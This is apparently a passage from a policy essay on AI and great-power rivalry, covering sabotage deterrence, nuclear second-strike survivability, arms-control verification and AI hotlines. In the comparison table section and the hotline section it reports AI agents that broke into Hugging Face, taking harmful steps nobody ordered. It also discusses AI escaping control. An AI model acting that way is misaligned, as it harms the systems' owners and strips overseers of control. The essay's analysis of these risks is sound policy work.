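These approaches can conflict. A data centre that a rival cannot damage helps with denial but removes the leverage that MAIM depends on. Leaving it exposed may reassure the rival but makes attacks by others easier. Mueller doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough, because the industry is large, spread among private companies and has much duplication. He recommends starting with the measures that conflict least with the others, such as better ways to identify attackers, and advises the leading power not to exaggerate what AGI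 will do for its military power.

Mazarr chooses protection over vulnerability. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, which was stable because neither side could strike first successfully, by making striking first the normal policy. He proposes instead that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI and makes its society harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience. Mazarr's proposal seems safer than MAIM if AI advances gradually. But if one state could gain a decisive advantage within months, a rival with no means of stopping it would have to rely on a promise.

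MIRI would keep the threat of sabotage but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues develop this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. An earlier line gives more warning, but states would have to give up more of AI's benefits before anyone has proved the danger.

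### More states watching

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their wider plan the "Multipolar Strategy", but nearly all the debate concerns the United States and China. MIRI's analysis excludes cases where a third state makes the threat. Delaney notes that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader because it cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models.

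When more states are watching, a real bid for dominance is harder to hide, but more governments could also attack over a false alarm. The table illustrates this with invented figures. Each state watching has a 5 per cent chance a year of a false alarm that would lead it to attack and a 50 per cent chance of noticing a real bid, and the states judge independently.

| Who can act | Yearly chance of an attack by mistake | Chance of acting on a real bid |
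|---|---|---|
| One watcher | 5% | 50% |
| Five watchers, any one may attack | 23% | 97% |
| Five watchers, two must agree | 2% | 81% |
| Five watchers, three must agree | 0.1% | 50% |

If any of the five states can attack alone, the group detects more than a single watcher would, but the risk of a mistaken attack is more than four times as high. If two have to agree, the group still detects more than a single watcher and is less likely to attack by mistake. But no state can be sure that the others will wait for a second opinion, particularly if they think they have only weeks to act. One misleading report could also convince all the states that share intelligence, which would reduce the benefit of a second opinion.

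The table also covers only one state being watched. As with inspections, five AI powers watching each other would make twenty pairings of watcher and watched, while two powers would make only two. If each pairing had a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack per year, the yearly risk of at least one such attack would be about 10 per cent with two powers and 64 per cent with five. Deutsch and Singer would object that a government with four rivals pays less attention to each, but less attention could mean either fewer alarms or less accurate ones.

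### Finding the saboteur, and finding a volunteer

Sabotage is also harder to trace when more states have a motive. If only China stands to gain from damaging an American project, Washington will suspect China. With four capable rivals, each can hope that suspicion will fall on another. In 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware disguised to look North Korean. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make such imitation easier. A third state could even sabotage one of two rivals in the hope that they would fight each other.

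When sabotage is hard to trace, deterrence becomes stronger in one way and weaker in another. A state that expects to escape blame has less to fear from retaliation, so its threat to sabotage is more believable. But it can also more easily attack a rival that has kept to the rules, and the victim is more likely to punish the wrong country.

States may also leave the sabotage to someone else. Everyone threatened by a bid for dominance benefits if it fails, but the saboteur alone risks retaliation. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose *N* states could each stop the bid, stopping it is worth *b* to each of them, and acting costs the saboteur *c*. If they cannot coordinate and all act with the same probability, the chance that nobody acts is

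(c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

If the burden of acting is half as large as the benefit, a single rival will always act. With two potential saboteurs, the chance that neither acts is 25 per cent, and with four, the chance that none acts is about 40 per cent. This is the buck-passing that Waltz expected among several powers. Buck-passing would also prevent some of the mistaken attacks in the earlier table, which was calculated on the assumption that every watcher acts on its own alarm.

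Real states would differ in what they stand to lose. The one with the most to lose from the leader's success, or the least to lose from a quarrel with the leader, would probably be the first to attempt sabotage, and that could be Russia rather than China. A saboteur also has to consider who else would gain. If there are only two AI powers, crippling the leader puts the other one ahead, but if there are five, China might take all the risk of delaying an American project only to see a third country take the lead.

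### Whether blocs shelter their members' projects

Blocs reduce the number of states likely to carry out sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to worry about a recursion, because they too would suffer if the developer lost control of it. But Japan or Britain would be very unlikely to attack an American data centre while relying on American military protection. If five powers formed two blocs, and the members of each shared intelligence and acted together, two judgements could go wrong instead of five. Allies could still object in less drastic ways, such as delaying the supply of chips or chipmaking machines.

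A bloc can also protect a project by spreading it across its members. An attacker would then have to hit several countries and might bring the whole alliance into the war. If the alliance is weak, though, data centres abroad may be easier targets than those at home, as Iran showed when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A tight bloc offers more protection, which makes the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on less credible.

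Ownership of an AI project might matter as much as its location. Mueller suggests that a multinational project could reassure China even without including it, if China believed that America's partners would restrain America. To do so, the partners would need control over how the project used its AI, such as the power to block military uses. If a bloc only stored spare copies of an American model in allied countries, sabotage would be harder, but China would have just as much reason to attempt it.

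## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Like MAIM, much of the debate about AI and war relies on Cold War ideas, such as hotlines, arms control and first strikes. How well those ideas apply to AI depends partly on how AI affects nuclear weapons. As long as the United States and China can each destroy the other's cities after absorbing an attack, neither can turn a lead in AI into conquest. If AI took away one side's ability to retaliate, it would remove the strongest barrier to war between the two countries.

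### Fearon's case that deterrence will hold

In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are part of a wider argument that AI will not remove this barrier. He begins with Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's people without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a war with a great power. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion too dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more. Fearon compares earlier great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation, and the side that cares more about the prize can outbid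 a stronger one.

AI could end mutual nuclear deterrence only by giving its owner a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. That takes thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success. Hacking the enemy's command network would disable its weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

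The defender can also respond, and Fearon mentions several ways:

- It can deploy decoys and choose its movements at random, which leaves an AI system nothing to predict.
- It can cut its nuclear command computers off from outside networks.
- If AI made the oceans transparent, it could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.
- It can get round missile defences with weapons that change course unpredictably, or with something like Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.
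- It could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

Decoys are cheap and fairly harmless, but a bomb hidden in a foreign port is hard to guard, and its discovery could start a war. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent can create new dangers. He also limits his claim to vital interests and allows that AI might still help a state seize territory for which a nuclear rival would not risk its cities. One of his examples is China using AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

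### The case that hidden weapons are becoming easier to find

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was already making second-strike forces less secure. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building many. Lieber and Press thought accurate missiles were defeating hardening and better sensors were weakening concealment.

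*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of an article, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. The 1985 missiles would leave about 166 silos standing, and the 2017 missiles about two.

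Submarines are harder to attack because the attacker has to find them first, but the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained why in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and, unlike them, had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to doubt the American submarine force. The evidence for a new era is therefore much stronger for silos than for quiet submarines with easy access to deep water.

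*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could create a "transparent ocean" and pinpoint mobile launchers on land. As Winter-Levy described it, software might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarines the software found. He doubts this would work reliably. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A navy could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

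AI might weaken a state's ability to retaliate even without locating its submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that fast autonomous weapons could disable the command centres that would order a counterattack.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost, rather than physics, has prevented a disarming strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence will run out of money first. By automating engineering work, AI could let the leading state afford radar satellites over every ocean, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

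Pimpale's own figures make that look optimistic. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so making both free would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Even if costs fell tenfold, a $10 million interceptor would still cost as much as a $1 million missile, and the other side could add decoys that cost less than either. Pimpale's argument is more convincing if one state falls far behind, because its costs would stay high while its rival's fell.

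### The odds of finding every weapon

An attacker has to find nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. If it has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 10 submarines, its chance of finding all ten is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 per cent. With 200 mobile launchers, even a 99 per cent chance of finding each gives only a 13 per cent chance of finding them all. If the enemy has both forces, the attacker has only an 8 per cent chance of finding everything.

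| Targets | Chance of finding each | Chance of finding all | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 200 launchers | 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 50 launchers | 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 10 launchers | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

To be 99 per cent sure of finding all ten submarines, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. For 200 launchers it would need 99.995 per cent.

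These figures are based on each search succeeding or failing independently, but real searches would share satellites and software. If all the searches relied on one sensor network that either worked or failed completely, the attacker would find all ten submarines 95 per cent of the time and none the other 5 per cent. If the attacker never missed more than one submarine at a time, it would find all ten only half the time. A government would therefore need to know how its errors were related as well as how common they were, and it could not learn this from experience because nobody has ever tried such an attack.

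The attacker must also destroy what it finds. By Winter-Levy's figures, a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. If missile defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, two of 200 would still get through on average.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes the optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. On that view, a 60 per cent chance of finding every submarine would tempt almost nobody to strike first. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in an 80,000 Hours interview whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president who had any doubt and ordered a strike would be risking retaliation against American cities.

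### Large and small arsenals

Small arsenals are much easier to eliminate. If a search has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher, it has a 13 per cent chance of finding all of 200 launchers but a 90 per cent chance of finding all of 10. Britain relies entirely on submarines and normally keeps one at sea, so an enemy would have to find only that one and destroy the others in port. Missile defence also helps more against a small arsenal, since it might stop a handful of surviving missiles but not hundreds.

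The arithmetic also explains why Lieber and Press oppose further cuts in nuclear weapons. Reducing 200 launchers to 50 raises the attacker's chance of finding them all from 13 to 61 per cent. China, by contrast, is expanding its arsenal. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected it to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Although this build-up looks aggressive from Washington, it may make a disarming strike against China less tempting.

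Waltz's remark that nuclear weapons simplify a world of several powers depends on each power being able to retaliate. If AI made only the smaller arsenals vulnerable, the two or three largest nuclear powers might still deter one another while the rest became more nervous. Defense Priorities, a Washington research organisation, reports a fear that smaller nuclear states will "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose their weapons.

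Rapid progress in AI could destabilize even the larger powers. A new class of submarine takes many years to build, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast advance in AI could change her conclusions. Pimpale expects governments to react before any disarming system exists, by enlarging their arsenals and preparing to launch as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch. Fearon's case is persuasive for the United States, Russia and increasingly China if they have years to adapt, but less reassuring in a crisis where one of them believes it has weeks.

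### Two technologies side by side

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that undermine several lessons of the Cold War.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible threshold | Test explosion | No single event |
| Countable stocks | Warheads, silos, submarines | Chips, but not methods or copies of a model |
| Civil and military use | Mostly separate facilities | Often the same model |
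| Control | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Copying | Requires scarce materials and large plants | Requires a file and enough chips to run it |
| Rate of change | Years or decades | Months |
| How it adds to power | Possession deters | Constant use brings gains |
| Danger from the system itself | Accidental explosion or launch | Actions its owner did not intend |

An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, and President Truman announced the test in September 1949. A powerful AI model has no comparable signature. Its developer can train it in private and may take months to discover everything it can do. Governments therefore cannot assume they will know when the balance of power has changed.

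Counting hardware is also less useful for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The superpowers could count missile silos by satellite, so in 1972 they could freeze the number of launchers and check the result. Inspectors might count chips in a similar way, but better methods let the same chips do more each year. A freeze on AI hardware would therefore slow a rival without keeping the balance between the two sides constant.

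The governments that negotiated in 1972 owned the weapons under discussion. Frontier AI belongs mostly to companies, and governments sometimes need access from those companies to learn what it can do. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that it had put its Claude model in a top-secret environment to help the US nuclear security agency evaluate risks. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need the cooperation of several companies on each side. This weakens Waltz's argument that two powers can bargain more easily than several.

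Soviet spies obtained detailed designs for the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still took until 1949 to produce the plutonium and build one. Governments could conclude that controlling materials slows the spread of a weapon even after its secrets leak. Someone who steals a trained AI model, however, needs only enough chips to run it. This weakens the case for export controls, and also the case for racing, because theft might shorten any state's monopoly.

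Negotiators may struggle to keep up with advances in AI. The talks that led to the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements lasted two and a half years, and during them the United States began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Chinese AI models nearly caught up with American ones on public ratings in less time, so a treaty that took as long to negotiate could be out of date before anyone signed it.

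Once a nuclear state has enough weapons to retaliate, a rival's larger arsenal makes little difference, as North Korea shows. AI adds to a state's power through daily use in research, industry and espionage, and nobody has identified a level at which a state has enough. Each side would therefore still gain by pulling ahead, so two equally advanced AI programmes would not by themselves produce a stalemate like mutually assured destruction.

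Unlike a stored warhead, an AI agent can take harmful steps that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The accidents of the Cold War came from the people and equipment around the weapons. Cold War governments could regard the enemy's arsenal as the main threat and their own as protection. A government with advanced AI also has to worry about its own system, so being first does not necessarily make it safer.

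### The arms-control dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe focus on the overlap between civil and military AI in a chapter in the same collection as Fearon's. They consider how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to examine a technology closely when its uses look alike, but doing so exposes other secrets when the technology is widely used. AI has both problems, which puts it in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

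Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. But inspectors checking a general-purpose AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are fundamentally flawed. Their objection applies to the request some governments made in September 2026 for the UN to consider such a body.

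AI could also draw other weapons into the dead zone. A navy could fit missiles to a self-steering cargo ship, which would not need the crew quarters that help to identify a warship. But governments can sometimes make military technology easier to recognise. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and the space rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

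Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to create a similar distinction in AI by forming a cartel. Its members would require military AI systems to carry verifiable digital watermarks, use special chips or run on separate networks. They would audit one another and share military AI only with allies that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to large markets.

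They think AI has spread too widely for one dominant state to impose such rules, and cite DeepSeek's progress despite American chip controls. They also reject a deal between two powers alone, because companies and other governments matter too much. That argument is stronger for companies than for other governments, since only the United States and China have developers competing at the frontier in 2026. Still, the two governments might need other countries to enforce export rules.

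The plan's weakness is that a watermark identifies only the systems that carry it. A state could leave the mark off a military system and call it civilian, and inspectors would then need the same intrusive access that makes AI arms control difficult. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to have incentives to cheat and propose regular audits, but audits of declared military systems would not find undeclared ones. The cartel would also do little about a company that trained a dangerous general-purpose model for civilian customers.

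Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspecting the most dangerous projects. They argue that a state's superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few links to the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked before under these conditions. This would probably be true of a separate government laboratory, but much less so of a company that trains its next model in the same data centres it uses to serve millions of customers.

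### A hotline without a clear trigger

The Tribune contrasts the planned AI channel with the 1963 hotline and says that without an agreed threshold for using it, nobody would know when to pick up the telephone. A missile launch has a time and a place, and the country responsible is usually clear, but an AI incident can look like an ordinary crime or a software fault for days. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July, but the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Washington could not have warned Beijing during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

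The hotline is a more encouraging precedent when its later years are included. In 1971, eight years after opening it, the superpowers agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war, and of unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems. Washington and Beijing could also start with a working channel and agree later on which events to report. Events that the victim can observe, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital or a military network, would be the easiest to define. A duty to report that a model had become dangerous would be much harder to apply, since its developers might disagree about whether it had.

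### The "suicide region"

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, rejects the comparison with mutual assured destruction altogether. It argues that the first state to build AGI would gain such an overwhelming and lasting advantage that each side has reason to deploy an unsafe system before the other does. Both governments may know that the risk of catastrophe is high but fear defeat more. The article calls this situation the "suicide region" and dismisses as a delusion the hope that deterrence will prevent disaster.

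*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* develops a formal version of the argument. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a state is indifferent between striking first and waiting when the prize is worth

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose a state loses 10 by attacking and another 1,000 if the enemy retaliates. If its strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, the state attacks for any prize worth more than about 122. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. Secure retaliation therefore makes waiting safe. But in the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it completely, and waiting does not reduce the danger of a catastrophe.

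Fearon's argument gives reason to doubt that the winner of a race to AGI would dominate completely. A state that lost but kept its missile submarines could still retaliate against an attack on its territory, so it would not necessarily have to surrender. The suicide region can arise only if AI first defeats nuclear deterrence, or if governments at least believe that it will. Vaynman and Volpe also expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time. They think uncertainty about how long a lead would last should discourage drastic action.

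Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is another reply, and it holds even if the winner's advantage is decisive. Suppose each project has a 50 per cent chance of causing a shared catastrophe. A state that stops alone still faces that risk from its rival, and loses the race if the rival succeeds. If both stop, neither project can cause the catastrophe. Stopping is pointless only if the rival will race regardless, so each state needs good evidence that the other has stopped.

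The Lowy article is closer to this position than its tone suggests, since it calls for restructuring the game rather than relying on trust, and inspections would be one way to do that. The article is most convincing when it criticises the idea that building more chips and bigger models creates stability. Matching a rival's missiles can secure a state's ability to retaliate, but matching its AI gives no such protection and may bring both sides closer to an accident.

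### What carries over

*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that no other body of strategic thought rivals nuclear deterrence theory on subjects such as mutual vulnerability and managing escalation. It advises policymakers to keep using that literature, but with discernment.

Shared vulnerability still gives rivals a reason to cooperate. The United States and China could each suffer from a nuclear war or from an AI system that neither could control. Lonergan notes that a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could worsen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Fearon sees another common interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, much as the superpowers worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Preventing this would be difficult because the same biological research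 could bring enormous benefits, and outsiders would struggle to monitor it.

Shared vulnerability encourages restraint only if both sides recognise it. Hiroshima and the test explosions that followed left no doubt about what nuclear weapons could do. Governments still disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, and a government that thinks the danger is small will see little reason to slow down. This is another reason for the two sides to exchange evidence about accidents, even before they agree on what counts as an incident.

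Verification is also still useful, although it will reveal less about AI than it did about missiles. Satellites let each superpower count the other's launchers without entering its bases. The closest equivalent for AI is the monitoring of chips and large data centres that Barnett recommends. This would expose fewer secrets than inspecting the models. It could show that a rival was not assembling the computing power for a much larger training run, and a government that knew this would have less reason to rush its own.
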